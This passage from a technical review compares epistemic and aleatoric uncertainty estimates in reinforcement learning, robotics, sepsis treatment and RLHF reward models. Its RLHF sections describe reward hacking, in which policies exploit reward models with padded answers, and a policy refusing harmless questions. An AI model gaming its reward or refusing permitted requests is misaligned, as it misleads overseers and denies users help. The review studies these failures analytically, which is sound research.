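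Two of the four estimators measure disagreement between predictions. The ensemble compares predictions from several networks, while dropout compares repeated predictions from one network with random parts switched off. The other two estimators respond to distance from the training data. Deep kernel learning assigns high uncertainty to states unlike those in the training data, but it does not separate out the noise. The evidential network estimates how common similar states were in training and uses a vague prior when they were rare.

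Charpentier and colleagues created the unfamiliar world by replacing everything the agent observed with random numbers. The epistemic estimates of deep kernel learning and the evidential network distinguished this world from the training world very well, while those of dropout and the ensemble distinguished the two poorly. Only the evidential network's epistemic estimate fell during training, as an estimate of ignorance should.

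The poor result for ordinary ensembles fits Hoel and colleagues' finding that when the added random networks had too little weight, the truck's agent often failed to identify the faster traffic as unfamiliar.

Charpentier and colleagues also disturbed the agent's observations, its actions or the dynamics of the task, by increasing amounts. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network gave higher epistemic uncertainty for most of these disturbances. They detected disturbed observations most reliably and disturbed actions least reliably. The researchers did not report aleatoric estimates for these tests, so the results do not show whether those estimates also rose with the disturbances.

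A rise in the epistemic estimate is correct here, because a world that becomes noisier after training is also unfamiliar. To separate noise from unfamiliarity, an experimenter could train one agent in a quiet world and another in a noisy one, then test each in the world where it trained. The agent in the noisy world should have a higher aleatoric estimate but, with enough data, about the same epistemic estimate.

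The study also compared agents that used different estimates to choose actions. Each agent drew one possible return for each action, from either its epistemic or its aleatoric distribution, and took the action with the highest draw. Epistemic draws led to higher rewards during training and in the disturbed worlds, even when both agents had trained in the same way. But neither agent was averse to either kind of uncertainty. Like Depeweg and colleagues' tests of where to request new data, the result is a reason not to use noise to guide exploration, but it does not show which kind of uncertainty an agent should avoid.

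### What a fallback costs

Hoel and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the results, but a designer has to choose one. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of electricity networks, sets the threshold from data. A learned policy controls the network until its epistemic uncertainty reaches the threshold, and then a conservative controller based on conventional optimisation takes over. The designer compares the learned policy with a reference policy on separate calibration data and identifies critical states by how much worse the learned policy does. The designer then sets the threshold low enough to miss only a chosen share of these states. If that share is 5%, the conservative controller takes over in 95% of the critical states in the calibration data. This method does not limit how often it takes over in harmless states.

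Unnecessary takeovers can hurt performance. In *Centaur* (2025), a driving study, fallbacks triggered by uncertainty noticeably lowered the driving score, whichever measure of uncertainty was used. The measure that identified failures best scored lower than a less accurate one, because it triggered the fallback most often and the fallback trajectories were very conservative.

An agent can instead ask for help while it is still learning. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a car in the CARLA simulator to cross intersections without traffic lights. A rule-based expert took over if either kind of uncertainty was high compared with its own recent values. When the expert drove for five steps and then returned control for five, the car crossed successfully in 74% of tests,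 compared with 67% for an agent trained without advice. In the densest traffic, the rates were 61% and 55%. Advice lasting only one step brought no improvement, so the length of the help mattered as well as its timing. Both triggers were active throughout, so the experiment does not show which one was useful.

The trained car had no expert to call on. In a further test, it braked to a stop when its aleatoric estimate exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. The success rate rose from 74% to 76%, well within the variation between runs. With the brake, the success rate of a version using a different epistemic estimate fell from 73% to 71%. Abouelazm and colleagues describe both results with the brake as better than all earlier configurations, but the second was not. They did not test a brake triggered by the epistemic estimate.

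*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) uses the two estimates for different decisions in damaged robots. After the damage, the robot makes two fairly safe test movements, and a model uses the results to predict how it will cope with different terrain. The chance of completing a route is the product of the chances for its parts, and a route counts as feasible if that chance is at least 70%. A route with three stretches at 90% each is therefore feasible (73%), but adding a fourth makes it infeasible (66%). A separate guard measures how unfamiliar the robot's behaviour is, and if it is too unfamiliar, the trip is cancelled whatever the predicted chances. All the planners compared use this guard, so the comparison does not show how much it contributes.

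### Advice to doctors

In medicine, a person may make the decision that depends on the estimates. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) applied UA-DQN to the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agent learned from intensive-care records which doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs to recommend for each four-hour period. The researchers simplified the records to 752 patient states and 25 possible treatments.

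Festor and colleagues first checked the estimates in two grids. In the first, which had no noise, they removed most of the agent's experience of the central cell, and the epistemic estimate was high there. In the second, wind pushed the agent towards a cliff with a probability of 20%. The aleatoric estimate was highest where the wind affected the return most, and fell as the agent approached the goal. In the sepsis model, the epistemic estimate was high only in rarely visited states.

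The study proposes showing doctors both estimates. A doctor would give the recommendation little weight when epistemic uncertainty is high. When epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, the doctor would watch the patient closely, because the patient's course is hard to predict even with plenty of data. The study includes a sketch of such a display but no test with doctors and no comparison of treatment policies, so it shows how the estimates behave but not whether they improve decisions.

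In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) describe a system that accounts for ignorance when it recommends a treatment. The system scores each treatment by its expected value and by how likely a doctor would be to choose it, then lowers the score if the ensemble's estimates are uncertain. It shows the doctor the distribution of outcomes but uses only the average in the score, so it is averse to ignorance and neutral to chance.

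The ensemble became less certain as patients deteriorated, partly because the records contain few examples of deteriorating patients. The penalty is therefore largest when the choice of treatment matters most. The study also used only past records, so nobody knows how the patients would have responded to the recommended treatments.

### Robots outside simulation

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) tested both responses on physical robots. Its planner predicts traction, the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed it was told to reach. Plants that look alike can give very different traction, which the planner treats as chance. It simulates each path using the CVaR of the traction, so it assumes worse traction than average. It also penalizes terrain unlike anything in the training data.

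The test of aversion to chance used a small radio-controlled car on an indoor track, with a short cut through artificial vegetation and a longer way around. Each planner drove five trials of two laps. The planner that used the worst 80% of traction values had the fastest times and no failures. The neutral planner, which used average traction, turned too late for the short cut, took longer and collided more often. The planner that used the worst 60% was slower than the one that used the worst 80%.

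Part of the benefit may come from correcting an error, because a planner that uses average traction underestimates the average crossing time. Suppose a 10-metre patch has either 100% or 20% traction, with equal probability, and the car is told to drive at 1 metre per second. The crossing takes either 10 or 50 seconds, with an average of 30. A planner using the average traction of 60% expects about 17 seconds. Averaging only the worst 80% of values lowers the traction to 50% and raises the estimate to 20 seconds, which is still too short. Another planner in the experiment calculated the cost separately for many samples of traction, and it consistently took the detour.

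The test of aversion to ignorance used Spot, a four-legged robot, outdoors. Its model was trained on five minutes of walking, in an area with much shorter vegetation than the test area. Both versions of the planner used the worst 90% of traction values, but only one also penalized unfamiliar terrain. In six trials without this penalty, the robot got stuck and people had to steer it to open ground. It needed no help in the six trials with the penalty, and it reached its goals faster.

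Each response therefore changed what a real robot did. But Cai and colleagues ran the two tests in different places and did not test a physical robot that avoided unfamiliar terrain while remaining neutral to chance. They also ran few trials.

*SEVI* (2026) reports a more recent comparison of two gates on a real robot inserting a USB plug. Each gate switched the robot to a recovery movement when it classified the situation as unsafe. One gate used only predicted risk, and the other also used epistemic uncertainty. The policy, thresholds and recovery movements were the same for both. Adding epistemic uncertainty increased the success rate and reduced unsafe events, both when the robot had to back away from a wrong contact and when it had to free itself after getting stuck.

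The experiment had only three runs per condition and no gate that used epistemic uncertainty alone. As with ThriftyDAgger, a high predicted risk does not necessarily mean a noisy outcome. The comparison shows that detecting ignorance adds a benefit beyond predicting danger, but it does not show how a gate based on noise would have performed.

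## Rewards learned from human ratings: unfamiliar answers and divided raters

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers infer the reward from a large set of comparisons that people make between answers. These comparisons serve as evidence about the intended reward, as the written proxy does in inverse reward design.

### From comparisons to a policy

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe three stages of training. Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers, often written by experts. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that it writes answers the reward model scores highly.

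The reward model usually gives each answer a single number r and assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of 1 means that 73% of choices favour the better answer, and a gap of 3 means 95%. During the last stage, a penalty for departing from the original language model limits how far the policy can move. With long training, the policy still tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while the answers become padded or needlessly cautious, which is a form of reward hacking.

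A reward can be uncertain because the answer is unlike the training data, which is epistemic uncertainty, or because raters disagree, which researchers usually treat as aleatoric. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) illustrates the first kind with ten reward models that had the same data and settings but gave the same answer different scores. An ordinary reward model's output does not distinguish between the two kinds. A predicted preference of 50% could result from a thousand raters splitting evenly or from a lack of relevant training data.

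### Is disagreement between raters chance?

In the earlier experiments, chance came from wind, slips or fluctuating prices. A chatbot's surroundings have no such noise. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that adding a given word to a text always produces the same new text. Any noise must therefore come from the policy's random choice of words or from the raters.

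Some of the disagreement between raters looks like chance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the reasons judgments vary. But it also lists culture, expertise and instructions, and notes that some tasks may have no single correct preference, because an answer that one user finds thorough may seem long-winded to another.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, a college admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants.

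Users' income would explain most of this disagreement, so by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's criterion the disagreement is epistemic for a developer who can ask about income and aleatoric for one who cannot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes reward models that use information about the rater or fit different rewards to different people or groups. If the chatbot must give everyone the same answer, however, knowing what each group wants does not settle which group to favour, because that is a choice between values rather than a matter of ignorance or chance.

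Disagreement among raters also differs from ordinary noise in who bears the loss. A driver's good and bad trips on a noisy route average out, whereas a student who needs the grant gets the worse answer every time.

#### What the comparisons leave out

Suppose that hearing about the grant is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else, compared with not hearing about it. The average is 1.2, so an agent that maximised average value would mention the grant. But an answer that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons, so an ordinary reward model ranks that answer lower.

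Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule based on the average share of comparisons each answer wins. This rule reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model is therefore not truly neutral, even if it has no penalty for uncertainty.

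Penalising disagreement would not reliably help the low-income students. Suppose we assign zero to leaving the grant out. The value of mentioning it then has a standard deviation of 4.4 across users, so a penalty of 0.5 per unit lowers its score from 1.2 to −1.0, and the agent leaves the grant out. If we instead assign zero to mentioning the grant, leaving it out is worth −10 to some users and 1 to the rest. The penalty then applies to leaving it out, so the agent mentions the grant. Comparisons provide only differences in reward, so we cannot use them to decide which option should be zero. The same problem arose for the worst-case planner in Lavaland.

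This also affects ensembles, because two reward models can agree on every comparison while one model's scores are all higher by the same amount, and that gap would look like ignorance. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, therefore trains its ensembles with a term that keeps the rewards centred on zero.

### Aversion to disagreement alone

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts a probability for each of several reward levels. The distribution represents hidden context rather than uncertainty from limited data, so it can stay wide however many comparisons the developers collect. An agent that avoids answers with bad lower tails is therefore averse to disagreement, but the method isn't designed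 to make it averse to ignorance.

The test used a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model received no label showing which standard applied to each pair. It then scored pairs of ready-made answers, one harmful and one safe, to prompts designed to trick chatbots. The averse versions ranked each answer by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution.

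| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, neutral | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward levels, neutral | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Reward levels, averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

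Each averse version used the same trained model as its neutral counterpart, so the aversion alone changed the ranking. The best improvement over the standard model is smaller, from 25.1% to 13.4%. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards, so the experiment does not show how often a chatbot would write harmful answers.

Raters in this dataset disagreed because they were given two sets of instructions, which a developer could have recorded. The 1st percentile also gives most weight to the standard under which an answer scores lowest. For these prompts, that was probably the harmlessness standard, so caution led to safer rankings. Caution would not have this effect if the lowest ratings came from people who disliked a useful answer.

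### Discounting rewards for both kinds of uncertainty

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) gave one agent an aversion to both ignorance and chance. The main tests used small grids, not a chatbot. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step. It also received 4 for each visit to a trap square, although these visits were bad under the true objective, which the agent never saw.

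The agent trained five estimators of each action's value, and their standard deviation σ_m measured ignorance. Three simulated annotators rated the rewards, and the standard deviation σ_h of their ratings measured disagreement. The agent then scored each action by

μ / (1 + λ(α σ_m + β σ_h))

where μ is the average estimated value. With Singha's settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, this becomes μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h). An action worth 4 with both standard deviations at 0.5 scores 2.

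The formula penalises uncertainty only when μ is positive. An action worth −4 with the same uncertainty scores −2, so uncertainty makes it look better. Singha's proofs that the filter acts as a penalty assume a positive value, but some values in the grids were probably negative because every step reduced the reward.

On the largest grid, ten by ten, Singha's agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with 4,290 times for a standard agent called DQN, which Singha reports as a 93.6% reduction. Three conservative methods did no better than DQN. In a separate comparison, also over the last 100 episodes on a ten-by-ten grid, Singha's agent made 10 visits and a baseline made 141. The relative reduction is similar, but these counts are hard to reconcile with the first set.

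The agent avoided the traps but did not always complete the task. On the largest grid, its average reward was 1.23 per episode, far below the 10 it could get at the goal. On the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, exactly the penalty for using all 40 steps without reaching the goal, but its observed return was 9.1, about what reaching the goal quickly would earn. The two returns should be nearly equal because the agent almost never visited the traps, so it is unclear whether it reached the goal there.

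#### Removing one source

Singha also ran the agent with each source of uncertainty removed, which amounts to a test with all four kinds of agent.

| Uncertainty that lowers an action's score | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| None, standard agent | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| None, both kinds estimated but not used | 13.5 ± 2.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement only | 4 ± 1.5 |
| Annotator disagreement only | 9 ± 2.3 |
| Both | 0 ± 1 |

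Each aversion reduced trap visits on its own, and the one based on the ensemble reduced them more. But removing either aversion also lowered the total penalty. To show that the agent needs both, Singha would have to strengthen the remaining penalty and check whether the agent still does worse than with both.

The experiment also made the traps something that both aversions would lead the agent to avoid. According to the appendix, the third annotator's errors had a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else. The typical spread between the three annotators was therefore about 0.6 at a trap and 0.2 on other squares, so disagreement about the traps was built into the simulation. The main text instead describes one annotator as consistently somewhat tempted by the traps. A sharper test would include an unfamiliar trap that the annotators agree on and a familiar one that they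 disagree on, so that the two aversions should lead the agent away from different squares.

They should also differ over time. The traps reliably gave a reward of 4, so an agent that kept visiting them would become more certain of that misleading reward, and σ_m would fall. Singha found that σ_m tended to fall with experience, while σ_h stayed high at the traps. The ensemble penalty probably worked because the agent avoided the traps early and so never learned their value well.

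#### Noisy annotators and shared mistakes

Singha then added random noise of up to 30% to the ratings. The baseline's safety violations rose from 6.2 to 23.4, while those of the agent with both penalties rose only from 0.3 to 0.4. Such noise makes annotators disagree more, so the filter can detect it.

A mistake that all the annotators share is harder to detect. Singha assumes that

average size of the reward error ≤ f(σ_m, σ_h)

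where f increases with both measures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a case that could break this assumption, in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. Suppose every rater gives such an answer 8 when it deserves 2, and the training data contain many answers like it. The raters agree and so do the reward models, so both measures are near zero, but the error is 6. The assumption can still hold if f(0, 0) is at least 6. Because f is increasing, it would then allow an error of at least 6 everywhere, and a low uncertainty would no longer indicate a reliable reward.

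The filter can even turn a correct choice into a wrong one. Suppose a second answer should score 9, and three raters give it 7, 9 and 11. A neutral agent compares the averages, 9 and 8, and picks the better answer. Because the second answer's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the filter divides its 9 by 3. It leaves the 8 unchanged, so the averse agent picks the fluent wrong answer.

Singha acknowledges that the method is robust to inconsistency in human feedback but preserves systematic biases. The simulated physics tests are also inconclusive. In one, which used a walking robot, the agent's return stayed near 110 while the baselines reached about 350. Singha treats 110 as the sign of proper walking, based on a separate policy trained to move smoothly. But an agent whose caution only kept its return low would also appear successful by that standard.

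### Avoiding uncertain rewards or avoiding drift

Two methods from 2025 apply caution to language models themselves. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, penalise answers whose reward is uncertain. Their model, PURM, predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's reward. It then measures how much that distribution overlaps with those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy maximises

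mean reward − λ × average overlap

The overlap rose when Sun and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in part of the training data. It peaked when they swapped half the pairs, then fell as the reversed preference became more consistent. It was also higher on unfamiliar material, including mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese and Japanese. The overlap therefore rises with both kinds of uncertainty, and subtracting it makes the policy averse to both. *RewardUQ*, by contrast, classifies models that predict a mean and a variance as measuring aleatoric uncertainty.

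Overlap also depends on how close an answer's reward is to the rewards of the other answers. Suppose the other answers all have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new answer with the same distribution overlaps with them completely, while one with a mean of −4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of 0.14. With λ = 10, the value Sun and colleagues used, the bad answer scores higher than the ordinary one, at −5.4 against −10. This effect would be weaker with real answers, which have a range of rewards, but the penalty still does not measure uncertainty alone.

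Sun and colleagues trained a policy with each reward model and compared its answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A smaller OpenAI model judged the comparisons.

| Reward model | Best win rate | Training step of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble, average | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble, average minus a variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Ensemble, worst member | 50.3% | 896 |
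| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

All three ensembles, including the neutral one that used the plain average, reached their best results at the same step. The delay in the decline therefore probably came from averaging several models rather than from aversion to ignorance. Using the worst member instead of the average raised the win rate by 3.3 points.

PURM beat the standard model by 5.6 points. Without the penalty, PURM performed about as well as the standard model, and with λ = 50 its policy failed to learn a stable strategy. In the published examples, the standard model's policy refused harmless questions that PURM's policy answered. The penalty evidently changed the policy, but Sun and colleagues did not test the penalty with either kind of uncertainty removed, so we cannot tell which aversion mattered.

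Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, guard instead against the policy drifting away from the original language model. Their method, Ra-DPO, is a form of direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly to fit the comparisons. At each position in the text, it measures how much less likely the new policy is than the original model to produce each possible token (a word or part of a word). An earlier method, TDPO, averages this gap over the possible tokens. Ra-DPO applies CVaR or an exponential criterion instead, so large gaps count for more.

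The chance here is in which token comes next. Zhang and colleagues list conflicting human preferences as a separate source of risk and say they do not address it. Ra-DPO would therefore treat disputed and undisputed answers alike if they were equally close to the original model's behaviour.

On a standard test of answer quality that corrects for length, Ra-DPO won 55.7% of comparisons, against 52.2% for the matching version of TDPO and 44.7% for ordinary direct preference optimisation. The 3.5-point gap between Ra-DPO and TDPO is the best estimate of what the risk measure added, because the two methods otherwise use the same loss. Drift was also generally lower with Ra-DPO in Zhang and colleagues' plots. These win rates can't be compared with PURM's, because the policies, training methods and opponents all differed.

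Miao and colleagues' method also keeps the policy near familiar behaviour, but it measures distance in the reward model's internal representation. They found that answers that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers there, far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows with this distance from familiar answers, so a familiar answer that divides raters incurs little penalty.

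### What the existing penalties assume

Hahami and colleagues show that several penalties are special cases of one formula. Instead of a single reward, each answer has a distribution p of possible rewards, and the policy uses the effective reward

−β log E over p of exp(−r/β)

This is the certainty equivalent under the exponential utility that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis used. A smaller β makes the agent more cautious. They derive the formula by letting an imaginary adversary alter p, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change.

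As β grows, the effective reward approaches the average, which is equivalent to assuming that uncertainty does not matter. As β approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible reward, which is equivalent to assuming an adversary with almost no limits. If p is normal, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so using a variance penalty means assuming that rewards are roughly normal.

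That assumption can fail badly. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 10 and two score it 0. The average is 8 and the sample variance is 17.8. At β = 10, the exact formula gives 7.0 and the variance-penalized score is 7.1. At β = 1, the exact formula gives 1.6, but the variance-penalized score is −0.9, which is lower than any model's score. Small ensembles also make the variance hard to estimate. With five models and normally distributed rewards, the estimate's typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

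The formula does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, because it has only one distribution. Suppose that all ten reward models agree, but 80% of raters would give the answer 10 and 20% would give it 0. If p includes the raters' disagreement, it is the same as before, and the effective reward is still 1.6. Hahami and colleagues mostly have the first case in mind, and say that the variance is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty. But they offer the formula for any reward model that predicts a distribution, including PURM, whose distribution also reflects inconsistent ratings.

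Using one distribution for the raters within each reward model and another across the models would separate the cases, as the paired risk measures of Eriksson, Basu and colleagues do. The table gives the effective rewards at β = 1 when the formula applies only across the models (epistemic-averse) or only to the raters (aleatoric-averse).

| Source of the spread | One pooled distribution | Epistemic-averse | Aleatoric-averse |
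|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models disagree | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Raters disagree | 1.6 | 8 | 1.6 |

If a plain alternative scored 5 with certainty, the epistemic-averse policy would still choose the answer that divides raters, and the aleatoric-averse policy would still choose the answer that divides the reward models. A policy using the pooled distribution would choose the plain alternative over either answer.

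## Whether the measurements separate the two kinds of uncertainty

Two agents with different aversions can learn the same policy because both aversions favor it in that environment, or because the agents' estimates mix the two kinds of uncertainty. In the Currency Exchange ablation, removing the ensemble hardly changed the scores. There may have been little ignorance to avoid, or the single network's noise estimate may already have included it.

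The three routes to work show how to tell the explanations apart. Suppose both estimators give routes A and B a standard deviation of 6, although A is only noisy and B is only unfamiliar. With a penalty of 0.5, the aleatoric-averse and epistemic-averse agents both score A and B at 7, so both choose route C, which scores 8. With accurate estimates, the aleatoric-averse agent would choose B and the epistemic-averse agent would choose A. If C scored 10.5, both would choose C even with accurate estimates. In a small simulated problem, an experimenter can calculate the true values and give them to the agents in place of the estimates. If the agents then choose differently, their earlier choices matched because the estimates were inaccurate; if they still choose alike, the two attitudes lead to the same choice in that problem.

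### An ensemble of distributions

The usual estimator is an ensemble of networks that each predict a distribution. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, use one to decide which past steps an agent should learn from again. Each network estimates several quantiles of the return. If θ is one such estimate, then

Epistemic variance = average over quantiles of Var over networks of θ

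Aleatoric variance = Var over quantiles of (average over networks of θ)

Suppose two networks each estimate a low and a high quantile. One network gives 2 and 10, and the other gives 6 and 14. The low estimates have a variance of 4, as do the high ones, so the epistemic variance is 4. The average quantiles are 4 and 12, which gives an aleatoric variance of 16. The two variances add up to 20, which is the variance of all four numbers.

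Depeweg and colleagues' method, which takes the variance of the networks' means, gives the same split in this example. The methods differ if the first network's quantiles are 4 and 16 and the second's are 8 and 12. Both networks then have a mean of 10, so Depeweg and colleagues' epistemic part is 0 and their aleatoric part is 20. The formulas above still give an epistemic part of 4 and an aleatoric part of 16, because the networks differ in their estimates of how noisy the action is. An agent averse only to not knowing its expected return has no reason to avoid this action, but a penalty on the quantile-based epistemic estimate would make the agent less likely to choose it.

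### Disagreement that comes from noise or from training

Suppose five networks each learn from four different trips on a route with a noise standard deviation of 6. Each network's average has a standard error of 3, so the variance between networks is about 9. On a route with a noise standard deviation of 2, it is about 1. Part of this difference reflects real ignorance, because noise makes an average harder to estimate. But the networks were trained on 20 trips in total, and on the noisier route the average of all 20 has an error variance of only 1.8. The variance between networks therefore overstates the ignorance fivefold on both routes, and the absolute overstatement is larger on the noisier one.

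Carrasco-Davis and colleagues found that the epistemic estimate alone was a poor guide to what to replay. They divide it by the noise and use the priority

½ × log(1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance)

With an epistemic variance of 4, the priority is 0.80 if the noise variance is 1 and 0.11 if it is 16. On 57 Atari games, this agent had a higher median score than an otherwise identical one that replayed the steps with the largest prediction errors, which are often just noisy. Neither agent was averse to either kind of uncertainty, but the result shows that the two estimates can be useful together even if neither cleanly measures the kind it is meant to.

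Disagreement between models can also come from the training procedure. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analysed linear models with more weights than data points. After training, the variance between models is proportional to the square of the scale of their random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the apparent ignorance even though the data are the same. Changing this setting also changes how cautious an epistemic-averse agent is.

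### Agreement without knowledge

The opposite failure occurs when all the networks lack the same information. Young built a problem in which an outcome has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and the training records contain no information about which. The true epistemic uncertainty, measured by entropy, is 0.368 throughout training. The estimate from an ensemble of eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every network learned the best single forecast, 50%.

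If the outcome were a lever paying 100, the correct split of the payment's variance would be 1,600 from ignorance and 900 from chance. The trained ensemble would attribute all 2,500 to chance. An epistemic-averse agent would then pull the lever without penalty, while an aleatoric-averse agent would avoid it because of variance that comes mostly from ignorance. Young's networks learned from many simulated problems, which pushed them all to the same answer. According to Young, ordinary ensembles fall between this case and the one where the networks' starting weights determine their disagreement.

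Models that are too simple cause a related problem. If the networks in an ensemble can only fit straight lines to a curve, they all make similar errors and predict more noise to account for them. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that the ensemble then counts these errors as aleatoric uncertainty, and that sufficiently flexible models avoid the problem.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues try to detect errors shared by all the networks in an ensemble by adding the squared distance between their average estimate and the observed outcome to the estimate of ignorance. If all the networks estimate 10 and the action always returns 4, this adds 36. It also adds 36 on average when the estimate of 10 is correct and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. Dividing by the noise compensates for this when choosing what to replay, but a penalty on the enlarged estimate would make an agent averse to chance again. The method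 also needs an observed outcome, so it cannot detect ignorance about an untried action.

Even in a perfect ensemble, the kind of uncertainty that disagreement between the models represents depends on how the designer deploys them. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that the disagreement is epistemic if the designer will deploy one of the models and does not know which is best. If the designer deploys their average as a single predictor, the same disagreement becomes part of that predictor's entropy, which researchers usually call aleatoric.

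### Tests on image classifiers

Most direct tests of the separation use image classifiers, because researchers can add noise to the labels or ask several people to label the same picture. The standard measure is the entropy split, in which

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each prediction + remainder

The average entropy is the aleatoric estimate, and the remainder, called mutual information, is the epistemic one.

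In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) question whether these measures are sound even when the posterior is exact. If a learner knows nothing about the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the split gives 0.72 aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 only if the learner is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1, and such a learner knows more than the first. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information reflects conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

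This objection is weaker for an agent that cares about reward. Under total ignorance, the variance split also attributes one third of the variance to ignorance and two thirds to chance, which is reasonable because most of the possible probabilities would make the outcome noisy. Wimmer and colleagues' experiments raise a more practical problem. As they increased the training data from 1% to 100% of two image collections, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four cases, although the images were no less ambiguous. When they reduced the resolution of the images, the aleatoric estimate rose, as it should. For unfamiliar kinds of shapes, both estimates rose with an ensemble, while almost only the epistemic one rose with the Laplace approximation.

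*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the smaller CIFAR-10. For twelve of the methods, entropy can be used to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

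Mucsányi and colleagues obtained a much lower correlation, 0.15, by pairing two unrelated methods. They used an ordinary classifier's entropy as the aleatoric estimate and the Mahalanobis method, which measures distance from the training data, as the epistemic one. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted images, and its estimates were unrelated to disagreement between human labellers. However, it was the only method they had trained to detect those corruptions at that strength, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption became stronger.

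#### Changing one cause at a time

A high correlation does not prove that the estimates have failed. As de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, argue, if unfamiliar images also tend to be ambiguous, accurate estimates have to rise together. Nor is it enough for each estimate to rise with its own cause, because a program that reported total uncertainty twice would pass that test. They therefore changed the causes separately. In one experiment, they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. In the other, they kept the images and randomly swapped between 0% and 100% of the labels. Their error score is

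¼ × ( |ρ(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |ρ(epistemic, data) − 1| + |ρ(aleatoric, data)| + |ρ(epistemic, noise)| )

where ρ is the correlation between an estimate and the loss of accuracy caused by swapping labels ("noise") or removing data ("data"). A perfect separation scores 0.

On ImageNet, an ensemble trained from scratch scored 0.25. Its epistemic estimate passed, correlating at about 0.97 with the data effect and only 0.015 with the noise effect, but its aleatoric estimate failed because it followed the amount of data almost as closely (0.95) as it followed the noise. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned networks from the same pretrained weights, the epistemic estimates became very small and both unwanted correlations exceeded 0.9. This result is relevant to agents built on large pretrained models, because their ensembles often share a starting point.

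### Robot policies

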